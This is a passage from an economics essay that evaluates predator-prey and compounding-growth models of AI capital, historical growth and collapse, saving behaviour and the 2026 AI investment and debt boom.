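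Converting the yearly equations to differential equations introduces another problem. The conversion is accurate only when yearly growth is modest, but the fitted coefficients imply that, starting very small and without competition, AI capital would grow 47-fold in a year and physical capital 139-fold. Starting from the 2016 figures, the differential equations put AI capital at about 78 billion yuan in 2017 and above 160 billion in 2018, while the actual figures were 31.8 and 59.3 billion. The yearly equations track the data much better. They also approach the resting point without noticeable swings, but more slowly, closing about two thirds of a small gap each year, compared with 90 percent for the differential equations.

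Wang and Hu also vary each coefficient to see which ones most affect the resting points. For physical capital, its own crowding term accounts for 54 percent of the variation. For labour, the coefficient −0.000081 accounts for 62 percent, and they conclude that wages depend mainly on how China deploys AI. They label this coefficient the effect of AI on labour, but in their equations it is the effect of labour on AI. The coefficient for AI's effect on wages accounts for almost none of the variation.

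### A ceiling below the last observation

The two models predict long-run AI funding of 198 and 187 billion yuan, but funding had already reached 213.7 billion in 2023. The first model's yearly equations also had their largest error that year, predicting 183 billion from the 2022 figures. From the 2023 figures, both models' yearly equations predict a fall to about 210 billion in 2024, even though funding grew by 25 percent in 2023. Growth in 2024 would contradict both predictions. The chart that Wang and Hu cite as their source for AI capital includes an estimate for 2024, but they neither report it nor compare it with their forecast.

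The ceiling of 198 billion yuan, even if correct, limits the funds raised each year, not the stock of AI capital that builds up from them. These funds correspond to investment in the capital accumulation equation. If 10 percent of the stock wears out each year, the funds raised from 2016 to 2023 would have left a stock of about 720 billion yuan by the end of 2023. With funding constant at 198 billion, the stock would keep growing toward 1,980 billion. AI capital could therefore reach almost three times its 2023 level even if Wang and Hu's series levelled off. The physical capital series has the same problem.

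*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) builds a stock in this way. Using worldwide corporate investment in AI since 2013 and 10 percent depreciation, it estimates a stock of about $0.95 trillion in 2020. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) instead assumes that 15 percent of China's capital is AI capital because 15 percent of Chinese enterprises had adopted generative AI. That would be about $15 trillion in China alone. The first method is much better, because a company that adopts generative AI does not turn all its capital into AI capital. However, the corporate investment it counts includes acquisitions of existing companies, which create no new capital.

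### What a convincing estimate would need

A better study would start with stocks of chips, data centres and software, and would need far more than eight observations. Data on many industries or provinces would help, though detecting a long cycle would still require a long record. If a full boom and bust took ten years, Wang and Hu's data would be too short to cover one.

The equations should also allow for saturation and delay, so that researchers can use the data to distinguish between a stable node, a spiral and a limit cycle. They could then fit the model to the early years, forecast the later ones, and compare its errors with those of a constant-growth model. They should also test their method on artificial data in which the two series don't affect each other. If the method still finds a predator-prey relationship, as Wang and Hu's probably would, then finding one in the real data isn't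 evidence that it exists.

Even a good forecast would not show that AI caused the changes in physical investment, since a strong economy raises both. Researchers need events that affect AI investment and little else, such as foreign restrictions on the sale of AI chips, to establish causation.

Two other recent studies don't estimate how AI capital and other capital affect each other. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models how a new technology spreads through a network of firms and finds either a steady state or chaotic booms and busts, depending on two parameters. It compares its simulations with data from the market for NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, which is weak evidence about chips and data centres. Ribeiro fits competition equations to the incomes of Brazil's richest 1 percent and everyone else, and finds mostly stable coexistence between 1982 and 2008. Economists have much longer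 records for wages and employment, the two quantities in Goodwin's growth cycle.

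## How well each kind of equation has described past economies

Other economic records are much longer than Wang and Hu's eight years of Chinese data. They include two centuries of national income, more than a century of wages and employment in some countries, and rough estimates of the world's population over a million years. Compounding equations match the long trends well, but their forecasts conflict depending on how far back the data go. Predator-prey equations work best for ordinary business cycles, and models in which whole societies collapse have much weaker support.

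### Steady growth or acceleration

American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, which doubles it every 41 years, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Solow's model describes this pattern but doesn't explain it, because Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate. Charles Jones has suggested that steady population growth keeps the supply of new ideas growing steadily. But American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace.

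Over a longer period, growth has sped up enormously. The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so better technology mainly fed more people, who then had more ideas. This gives the equation

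growth rate of population = s × population^B

where s is a constant. Kremer's estimates of B, from data going back a million years, include 1.03 and 1.22. With either figure, doubling the population at least doubles its growth rate.

Kremer also used a kind of natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. By 1500 the largest landmass had the most advanced technology and the rest followed roughly in order of size, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This supports the theory, although five places are a small sample and they differed in many ways besides size, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

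*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) describes the same history as three eras of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Each era multiplied world output by a few hundred, and output grew about a hundred times as fast as in the era before. If that happened again, an economy that now doubles in 20 years would double in about 73 days. Hanson thinks such an era might begin within a century but calls the evidence weak because it comes from only two earlier transitions.

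### One equation for 12,000 years

Roodman fits a version of Kremer's equation to world output, Y, from 10,000 BCE to 2019:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Here δ is a constant that allows for depreciation, and the shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars. The estimate of B is 0.55, so doubling world output raises its growth rate by 46 percent. Most of the actual figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Half of the simulations that start from 2019 output reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way.

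The ancient figures are rough. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a version for general readers, writes that the series starts with 4 million people living on $400 a year each. Before 1800 the series is mostly population multiplied by a subsistence income, so it adds little independent evidence to Kremer's. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* concedes that, with such poor data, elaborate statistics may give no more insight than an ordinary argument.

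Roodman also tested the equation by fitting it only to data before a given date and then forecasting the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of these forecasts, so the equation underestimated the speed of the industrial revolution. Output since 1960 has been low relative to the forecasts. The equation does much worse with living standards. When Roodman fits it to income per person in France, used to represent the most advanced economies, the median simulation reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

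Small differences can also decide whether growth happens at all. Roodman runs two simulations of a version with separate equations for technology, capital, population and education. They differ only in the starting stock of everything except people, which is 0.03117 in the first and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy explodes around 1800. In the second, depreciation exceeds investment and the economy never escapes poverty. Compounding equations can produce permanent decline without any predator if an economy starts poor enough.

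### The slowdown since about 1960

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation like Kremer's to 2,000 years of population data. They predicted, half jokingly, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

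World output kept accelerating for slightly longer. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling took:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.1% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

Output doubled in the 15 years ending in 1975, then took more than 20 years to double again. With a B of 0.55, each doubling should take only about 68 percent as long as the last. The doubling after 1975 would then have taken ten years and the one after that seven, and output would have become infinite in about 2007.

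Roodman's later date of 2047 has a similar problem. Without the shocks and δ, output in the equation becomes infinite after 1/(B × growth rate) years. To reach that point in 2047, 28 years after 2019, world output would have to have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year. Starting from the actual rate moves the date to about 2069. Since this one correction shifts the date by two decades, the date is a poor guide to policy.

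The slowdown also has a plausible cause, which makes it harder to dismiss as a pause. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that labour, capital and technology could all accumulate over the past 10,000 years, and that growth stopped accelerating because of the demographic transition, in which richer families began to have fewer children. Higher output used to produce more people and therefore more ideas, but now it produces more capital and research spending without adding workers.

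History therefore supports Erdil and Besiroglu's argument that the old feedback could resume if AI lets investment produce workers and researchers again. But the historical data can't show whether or when AI will do so, and extending the curve without that assumption ignores the change that made growth depart from it.

The slowdown is less of a problem for Hanson's equation, in which growth settles at a steady rate within each era. World output has doubled about six times since 1860. Earlier eras gave way to faster ones after roughly eight doublings, so two more would bring the current era to about that point.

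### Goodwin's growth cycle

The most thoroughly tested predator-prey model in economics is Richard Goodwin's 1967 model of jobs and wages. It draws on Karl Marx's idea that booms use up the pool of unemployed workers that keeps wages low. In the model, employment is the prey and the wage share (called the labour share in earlier sections) is the predator.

The derivation takes three steps. Let E be the fraction of the workforce that has a job, W the wage share, and v the amount of capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. Workers spend all their pay and owners reinvest all their profits, so capital and output both grow at the rate (1 − W)/v. Productivity grows at the rate α and the workforce at the rate n, so employment rises only if output grows faster than α + n. Finally, real wages grow at the rate ρE − γ, faster when jobs are plentiful, and the wage share rises whenever wages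 grow faster than productivity. Together these give

dE/dt = (1/v − α − n)E − (1/v)EW

dW/dt = ρEW − (α + γ)W

These equations have the same form as the predator-prey equations for wolves and sheep, but with economic variables. High employment pushes up wages, and higher wages cut into profits. Firms then invest less, employment falls, and wages lag behind productivity until profits recover.

With parameters estimated for Australia from 1959 to 1994, the predator-prey model is in equilibrium when 95 percent of the workforce is employed and wages make up 90 percent of income. Small cycles around this equilibrium last 13 years. Output need not fall during them. If employment swings between 93 and 97 percent, output still grows by between about 2.9 and 4.9 percent a year. The predator-prey relationship makes employment and income shares cycle, while output and capital keep compounding.

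A reporting mistake led economists to think for years that the data had refuted Goodwin's model. When David Harvie tested the model on ten rich countries in 2000, he got cycles of between one and two and a half years, far shorter than any in the data. Grasselli and Maheshwari showed in *A comment on 'Testing Goodwin'* (2018) that the mistake had made the wage coefficients 100 times too large. The next table gives some of the corrected results.

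| Country | Wage share at rest | Actual average | Employment at rest | Actual average | Cycle length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 90% | 69% | 95% | 95% | 13 years |
| Canada | 93% | 71% | 93% | 93% | 10 years |
| Greece | 87% | 43% | 94% | 95% | 17 years |
| United Kingdom | 93% | 76% | 96% | 95% | 23 years |
| United States | 94% | 74% | 86% | 94% | None |

The length of the cycles is now believable, and so is employment except in the United States, where wages are estimated to grow more slowly when employment is high. The wage shares are far too high everywhere. Goodwin assumed that owners reinvest all their profits, so even a small profit share would keep the economy growing.

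Grasselli and Maheshwari (2018), in *Testing a Goodwin model with general capital accumulation rate*, let owners reinvest only part of their profits and measured wages more carefully. With data from 1960 to 2010, their resting points differ from the average wage share by only 2.5 percent of its value and from average employment by 0.5 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculate the resting wage share from average investment, profits and capital, and the result must be close to the actual average if capital has grown about as fast as output. The resting employment figure must also be close to its actual average if wages have grown about as fast as productivity.

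The model does badly on the harder test of matching the paths over time. Grasselli and Maheshwari say that the data don't even remotely resemble closed loops, and the model misses the long decline in the wage share in most of the countries. Ribeiro reports the same mixed result from an earlier test on Brazil, where the model's pattern was roughly right but its numbers were wrong.

Goodwin's prediction about the direction of the cycle has held up best, at least in the United States. *The distributive cycle* (Barrales-Ruiz, Mendieta-Muñoz and colleagues, 2021) finds that employment and output rise and fall first and the wage share follows, in cycles that typically last about ten years. Longer cycles are less certain. *Longer-run distributive cycles* (Barrales-Ruiz and von Arnim, 2017) finds a roughly 30-year cycle before 1980 but no clear equivalent since. In a 2010 study of 67 countries cited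 by Grasselli and Maheshwari, some followed Goodwin's pattern, some moved in the opposite direction and others had no cycle.

Even where Goodwin's pattern is clear, the boom may end because of debt that households took on during it, rather than because of wages. In *Goodwin and Household Credit-Driven Cycles*, Cauvel and Kim (2026) predicted American output and the labour share from household debt and government policy, without letting output and the labour share affect each other. The predicted series still moved in Goodwin's pattern. Cauvel and Kim warn that this shows only how a false impression could arise. But when they include debt, output and the labour share together, for the United States and then for 30 countries, debt appears to drive the cycle more than wages do. Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues, however, still find the wage effect after adding a financial variable.

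### Easter Island

Other authors use predator-prey equations for much larger declines. In 1998 the economists James Brander and Scott Taylor applied them to Easter Island, where Polynesian settlers had cleared a palm forest. The prey is the island's stock of trees and soil, S, and the predator is its population, L:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/M) − hLS

dL/dt = φhLS − mL

M is the largest stock the island can support, r is how fast the stock regrows when it is small, and h is how effectively people harvest it. φ sets how much the harvest increases survival, and m is the rate at which the population would decline without a harvest.

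Brander and Taylor set r at 4 percent a decade and m at 10 percent a decade. Their model starts with 40 settlers in the year 400. The population reaches about 10,000 soon after 1200, then falls by nearly two thirds before Dutch ships arrive in 1722. The swings die out because the resource limits its own growth, but a full cycle takes almost 1,500 years and the first swing is very large.

In Brander and Taylor's model, slow regrowth causes the collapse. They argued that the palms on Easter Island matured unusually slowly, while those on other Polynesian islands bore fruit within about a decade. With a regrowth rate (r) of 35 percent a decade, the model's population settles with hardly any overshoot. This helps explain why one island might collapse when others didn't, if the collapse happened.

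Easter Island did lose its forest, but the evidence that its population collapsed before European contact is poor. In 2006 Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo used radiocarbon dates to argue that settlers arrived only around 1200. They also blamed rats, which ate the palm seeds, for much of the deforestation. In 2024 geneticists who had sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders reported no sign of a population crash in the 1600s. Their results fit a small population that grew until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and smallpox killed or removed most of the islanders.

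The model's apparent fit to the population in 1722 is not enough to confirm it, because the equations come close to the usual estimate of around 3,000 under two opposite histories. With Brander and Taylor's original starting date, they give roughly 3,500 people in that year, after five centuries of decline. With 40 settlers arriving in 1200 instead, they give about 3,700 people, with the population still growing by 7 percent a decade.

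### Resources that do not grow back

Oil, unlike a forest, doesn't grow back, and a predator-prey model whose prey can't reproduce gives one boom and one bust. Economics from the Top Down uses conventional oil and gas in Alberta, Canada, as an example, with the fuel as prey and the wells as predators. Production peaked in 1998 and the number of active wells peaked shortly afterwards, which is the order the equations predict. But the essay also describes how American oil production fell for more than three decades, then rose to new records because fracking opened up rock that older wells couldn't exploit. The equations are good at describing how a fixed stock is depleted, but they can't predict when technology will enlarge it.

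World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), applies a similar idea to the whole planet. It has 12 main variables, including population, industrial capital, farmland, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the original standard run, resources are the prey and industrial capital is the main predator. As the best deposits run out, a growing share f of industrial capital has to go into obtaining resources, which leaves less to make new machines. World3 assumes that industrial capital lasts 14 years and that three units of it produce one unit of output a year. If 35 percent of that output goes into new industrial capital, then

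growth of industrial capital = 0.35 × (1 − f)/3 − 1/14

| Resources left | Capital used to obtain them (f) | Growth of industrial capital |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 50% | −1.3% |
| 20% | 70% | −3.6% |

The middle column, taken from the original model, produces the collapse. Growth looks healthy until 60 percent of the resources are gone, then turns negative before another 10 percent has been used. Nobody could have measured the values in that part of the column, because the world had never been so short of resources.

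Wang and Zhi (2025), in *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, summarise the main objections to World3, which are that scarcity raises prices, leading firms to find substitutes and invent new methods, and that the results are sensitive to the model's parameters and starting values. Their own model treats the economy as a predator that would shrink without the environment it feeds on. This is reasonable for an essential resource, but it assumes that growth cannot outlast the resource.

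More recent comparisons haven't settled the argument. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared four World3 scenarios with real-world data. The two that fitted best were one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which rapid technological progress prevents the worst of it. The scenarios had barely begun to diverge by 2020, so a good fit up to then is only weak evidence about which future to expect. In 2024 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the parameters to match recent data and still got overshoot and collapse, with somewhat later and higher peaks. But they kept World3's structure, so their result mainly shows that updating the parameters doesn't remove the model's built-in tendency to overshoot.

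Roodman gets a similar collapse by adding one equation to the accelerating growth model. Natural resources, R, grow slowly by themselves, and output uses them up:

dR/dt = 0.001R − 0.01Y

Resources start to shrink once output exceeds a tenth of the stock. At first this has little effect on output, because halving the stock lowers output by only 7 percent if the other inputs stay the same. But each unit of output keeps using up the same amount of resources, however scarce they become, until both the stock and output fall to zero. Roodman hopes that the scenario is unrealistic and points out that people in the model never change their behaviour. The fit to 12,000 years of output provides no evidence for this collapse, since Roodman chose the depletion rate to illustrate what could happen.

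### Elites and commoners

HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics), which Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published in 2014, adds inequality to the predator-prey model. Commoners are the predators and nature is the prey, which they harvest and turn into a store of wealth. Elites live off this store without producing anything. In the most unequal runs, each member of the elite consumes 100 times as much as a commoner.

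When everyone has enough to eat, both groups grow by 2 percent a year. As the store runs low, everyone's ration shrinks by the same proportion. The number of commoners stops growing when they receive two thirds of what they need, but elites then still receive 67 times what they need and keep multiplying. Suppose one person in 100,000 belongs to the elite, so that elites together consume a thousandth as much as commoners. If the number of commoners then stays constant, elites will consume as much as commoners do after about 345 years. Eventually too few commoners survive to feed everyone, and society collapses even though nature recovers.

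This collapse follows from the assumption that elites keep multiplying as long as they are well fed. Real elites have often had few children, and many societies have lived with extreme inequality for centuries. The population in HANDY can also collapse without any elites if people harvest nature too quickly, while slower harvesting gives a stable population or swings that die out. Motesharrei and colleagues mention Rome and the Maya as motivation but did not fit the equations to data from either. HANDY is best read as a thought experiment about how inequality might delay a response to scarcity.

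### What could deplete AI's capital

Capital such as data centres wears out unless people or machines keep producing it, so an equation in which it regrows on its own, as a forest does, starts from the wrong assumption. A model of an AI bust has to make capital grow through investment instead, and then specify what reduces that investment or destroys capital faster than depreciation does. Historical collapses of forests and fisheries can't supply this part of the model.

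Goodwin's equations do describe produced capital, but the predator in them is the wage share, W. If machines replaced all workers, W would be zero and capital would grow at the constant rate 1/v, as in the simplest model of full automation. Debt could still cause cycles in such an economy, even without rising wages to cause them.

The mechanism in World3 applies more easily to AI, because AI needs energy and minerals. Suppose scarcity means that an extra share f of capital must be used to obtain them. A fully automated economy then grows at a rate of sq(1 − f) − δ, where s is again the saving rate, q is output per unit of capital, and δ is depreciation. The next table applies this formula to Erdil and Besiroglu's figures.

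| Automated economy | Growth before depreciation | Depreciation | Value of f that stops growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per unit of capital as in the US in 2019 | 5.8% | 5% | 14% |
| Artificial workers cost $15,000 and last as long as other capital | 30% | 5% | 83% |
| The same, but a third of artificial workers wear out each year | 30% | 25% | 17% |

Short-lived chips make an AI boom much easier to stop, because most investment already goes into replacing them. Ordinary spending on power stations doesn't count towards f, because q already allows for the energy that machines normally need. Growth suffers only if each additional unit of energy or metal takes more capital to obtain than the last, which would show up as a lasting rise in their prices relative to other goods.

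## Whether saving and investment will keep up

An automated economy can grow at the rate sq − δ only if somebody keeps saving the fraction s. Both workers and owners of capital save today, so the national saving rate is an average of theirs, weighted by the labour share ω:

s = ω × workers' saving rate + (1 − ω) × owners' saving rate

If AI drives the labour share towards zero, the national saving rate will come to depend only on how much capital owners save. In *Robots Are Us*, their saving rate is zero or negative because retired owners sell all their assets. Jones and Tonetti instead assume that the economy invests 20 percent of output, regardless of who earns it. The next table shows the national saving rate under three assumptions, the last two of which use rates from Norway and the United States.

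| Labour share | Only workers save, at 20% | Everyone saves 7% | Workers save 17%, owners 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 7% | 31% |
| 50% | 10% | 7% | 34% |
| 20% | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| 0% | 0% | 7% | 51% |

### What owners do with their income

The American rates come from a 2004 study by Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes, which the economist Amir Sufi cites in lecture slides. Households between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income saved 17 percent of their income, and the top 1 percent saved 51 percent. Ranking people by current income exaggerates the difference somewhat, because people who have an unusually good year move up the ranking and probably save most of the windfall.

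By contrast, Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, used tax records for the whole of Norway and found that households with positive wealth set aside about 7 percent of their income, however rich they were. But the rich also own shares and houses that rise in price, and they mostly keep them. With those gains included, the top 1 percent saved about 50 percent of their income.

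The two kinds of saving have very different effects on growth. An investor who keeps her shares as they rise from $1 million to $1.1 million is richer, but nobody has necessarily built a new machine. Still, 7 percent probably understates what owners contribute, since share prices rise partly because companies reinvest some of their profits.

Researchers also disagree about how much saving by the rich has affected the distribution of wealth. Fagereng and colleagues calculate that Norway's wealth distribution would have changed in almost the same way if every group had saved the same share of its income. In *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, Blanchet (2023) attributes the growth in the richest 1 percent of Americans' share of wealth since the 1980s mainly to higher saving at the top.

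Even the Norwegian rate would keep capital growing, because households save out of income from which companies have already subtracted depreciation. If owners receive all the income and save a fraction s of it, capital grows at the rate s(q − δ). The next table applies this formula to Erdil and Besiroglu's figures.

| Owners' saving rate | Output per unit of capital as in the US in 2019 | $15,000 artificial workers, 5% depreciation | The same, 25% depreciation |
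|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2% | 10% | 9% |
| 17% | 4% | 25% | 21% |
| 51% | 12% | 74% | 64% |

An economy whose owners save 7 percent would grow at a third of the explosive rate, but it wouldn't go into the decline that *Robots Are Us* predicts.

This assumes that saving pays for new capital, which recent American experience gives some reason to doubt. Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, estimate that the top 1 percent saved 3 percentage points more of national income each year after 2000 than in the 1960s and 1970s. Investment did not rise, and the government and the other 99 percent saved less. Nearly two thirds of the increase in the financial assets of the rich was government and household debt. If a rich family saves money and lends it to a poorer family for a holiday, the poorer family's borrowing offsets the saving, so national saving doesn't rise. This supports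 Imas's worry that owners may save more than firms want to invest, although here borrowing by others absorbed the money and prevented a slump.

### What people leave to their heirs

The assumption in *Robots Are Us* that people leave no inheritances is even harder to defend. *The share of inheritance in aggregate wealth* (Garbinti 2018) recounts a dispute over how much American wealth was inherited. Franco Modigliani estimated 20 to 30 percent, while Lawrence Summers and Laurence Kotlikoff, who later co-wrote *Robots Are Us*, estimated 80 percent from the same data. Modigliani adjusted inheritances only for inflation. Kotlikoff and Summers also added the returns that each inheritance could have earned, even if the heirs had already spent part of it. *Who Reaches the Top?* (Van Langenhove 2026) gives a range of 35 to 45 percent from the literature.

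Many people die before they have spent their savings, so these inheritances don't prove that most families plan like dynasties. But the capital is passed on whether or not they planned it. At the 3.3 percent return in *Robots Are Us* before the shock, a dollar grows to $2.65 over a 30-year generation, so a family that passes on 38 percent of the total keeps its capital intact. At the 5.1 percent return after the shock, 22 percent is enough. Scarce capital earns a higher return, which makes it easier for a family to maintain its wealth while spending most of its returns.

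Inheritance protects the capital stock much better than it protects ordinary workers. Van Langenhove finds that 70 percent of the wealthiest tenth of Americans have received a gift or inheritance by their early sixties, compared with 24 percent of the poorest tenth. The survey behind these figures does not cover the very rich well. Overall, the evidence suggests that most households are more like the selfish savers of *Robots Are Us* than like dynasties, but that a wealthy minority keeps enough capital in the family to prevent the model's long decline.

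### The labour share in 2026

American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Gross domestic income measures the same economy as GDP by adding up what people and companies earn. The workers' share peaked at about 58 percent in 1970, and 2026 is on track to be the first year it falls below half since records began in 1929.

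The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labor share covers businesses and counts part of what the self-employed earn as pay. It fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter, as Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers*. At that pace, it would take more than a century to reach the 5 percent in Imas's example. A sudden collapse in wages from AI would therefore require the share to fall much faster than it has since 2000.

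AI can't explain most of the decline in labor's share of income, because the decline began decades ago. Hindustan Times lists cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very large, profitable companies as causes. Part of the decline is an accounting effect, because more partners in law firms and hedge funds now receive their pay as business profits.

A boom in profits explains much of the recent fall in the labour share. Profits reached a record 13.2 percent of domestic income in the third quarter, compared with 9 percent in the year before the pandemic. AI contributes to this boom through technology companies, which make large profits and employ few people. Alphabet earned about six times as much as Walmart in 2025 with less than a tenth as many employees. But Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by economists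 at the New York Fed, finds that the labour share has followed much the same path as in earlier recoveries. The share fell within industries, and shifts of output between them contributed little. The industry data end in 2024, too early to capture much effect from AI agents.

### A race to own capital before AI arrives

People might also save more in advance, so that they own some of the machines that replace them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models this as a race. When transformative AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year and AI does all the work. The total amount of labour stays the same, but its wages now go to households according to their wealth at that moment:

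household's share of AI labour ∝ (its capital / average capital)^λ

If λ is 0, everyone gets an equal share of AI labour, as if the government gave each worker a machine to do her job. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labour. Maresca assigns each year a probability that transformative AI will arrive, based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and by Metaculus users.

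Capital in this model pays its ordinary return and also gives its owner a chance at a larger share of all future wages. For Maresca's parameter values, that second benefit is roughly

extra return ≈ p × λ × 97 × (consumption / capital)

Here p is the chance that AI arrives next year. If people consume a tenth of their capital's value each year and λ is 1, a 1 percent chance of AI next year adds almost 10 percentage points to the return on saving. The effect is so large because Maresca's households discount the future by only 1 percent a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the same chance would add only about 2 points.

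| Interest rate in the first year | One-year loan, Cotra | One-year loan, Metaculus | 30-year loan, Cotra | 30-year loan, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| Proportional to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Strongly favouring the rich (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

With a λ of 1, households begin by saving about 80 percent of output. They accumulate so much capital that its ordinary return falls, but interest rates stay high because nobody will lend at a low rate when owning capital also brings a claim on AI's wages. Since every household does the same, none ends up with a larger share of those wages. With a λ of 0, households expect to be rich soon, so for the first 5 to 12 years they spend more than the economy produces.

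Maresca concedes that a saving rate of 80 percent is extreme. The model also assumes a fixed quantity of AI labour, so the race is bound to be wasteful. If savings could pay for more artificial workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the same race would make the boom come sooner.

### What interest rates show

Interest rates in 2023 and 2024 showed no sign of such a race. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that long-term US government bonds yielded about 4.25 percent on average in those years, before inflation. Maresca's 30-year rates of 12 percent or more are after inflation. Most investors may not have expected transformative AI soon, or may not have expected their wealth to determine who controls it. The model may also exaggerate how much people would save.

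A more sensitive test is how bond yields move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. In standard theory, yields rise if investors expect faster growth or fear extinction, because people have less reason to save when they expect to be richer or doubt they will survive. Instead, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

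In the simplest model, this means an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. Björkegren, responding to a 2025 version of the study, points out that the combined effect is puzzlingly large, since the releases of 2023 and 2024 alone would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points.

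Björkegren also added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about a tenth of a point around closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to read the results as a forecast of growth. The difference may arise because investors care who will profit from AI, or because the release dates coincided with other news.

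Andrews and Farboodi give several ways good news about AI could lower yields without lowering expected growth. For example, the gains might go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds, or faster growth might make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, enough to lower yields by 0.7 percentage points if markets fully priced it in. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so we can't use bond markets to estimate when AI will transform growth.

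The longer record fits abundant saving by the rich better than it fits the capital shortage that raises interest rates in *Robots Are Us*. Liberty Street Economics' *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026) shows that the American labour share and the underlying real interest rate have fallen together for 25 years, the latter from between 2.5 and 4 percent to about 1 percent. Slower growth and longer lives could have lowered both, so this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

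### The investment boom of 2026

For now, AI companies are investing a great deal of other people's savings. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, are on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to the Bank of England report that Milliken and Seers describe in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reports that this is more than double the 2025 amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

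The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) projected that outside financing, mostly debt, would pay for about half of AI infrastructure. If bonds cover half of the hyperscalers' spending, a rough estimate of that spending is $610 billion a year. This would equal nearly 2 percent of American national income, or about a sixth of the $3.5 trillion needed each year to maintain the country's capital stock.

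In November 2026 the Bank warned that this financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker guarantees the debts of companies that buy its chips. Bloomberg reports in *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments, such as long leases, now exceed $4 trillion. Many of these commitments don't appear as debt in the companies' accounts, so lenders struggle to judge whether a company could pay if AI revenue fell short of expectations. One warning sign is that companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November and then regained part of it, according to World Journal.

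In its summer report, the Bank of England (2026) saw little evidence that AI borrowing was making it harder for other companies or governments to borrow. By November it thought AI borrowing could become large enough to push up real interest rates worldwide. Rising rates would suggest that savings are scarce relative to investment, the opposite of the slump in Imas's model. However, the war in the Middle East and higher inflation have also raised rates in 2026, so their recent rise isn't conclusive evidence of scarce savings.

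### Railways and optical fibre

Investors have lost fortunes on new infrastructure that still got built. British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. At the peak of construction in 1847, railway building took about 7 percent of national income, several times AI's current share by the rough estimate above. The network still grew from a little over 2,000 miles in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850, and passenger numbers more than doubled. British output grew by about a quarter in the following decade.

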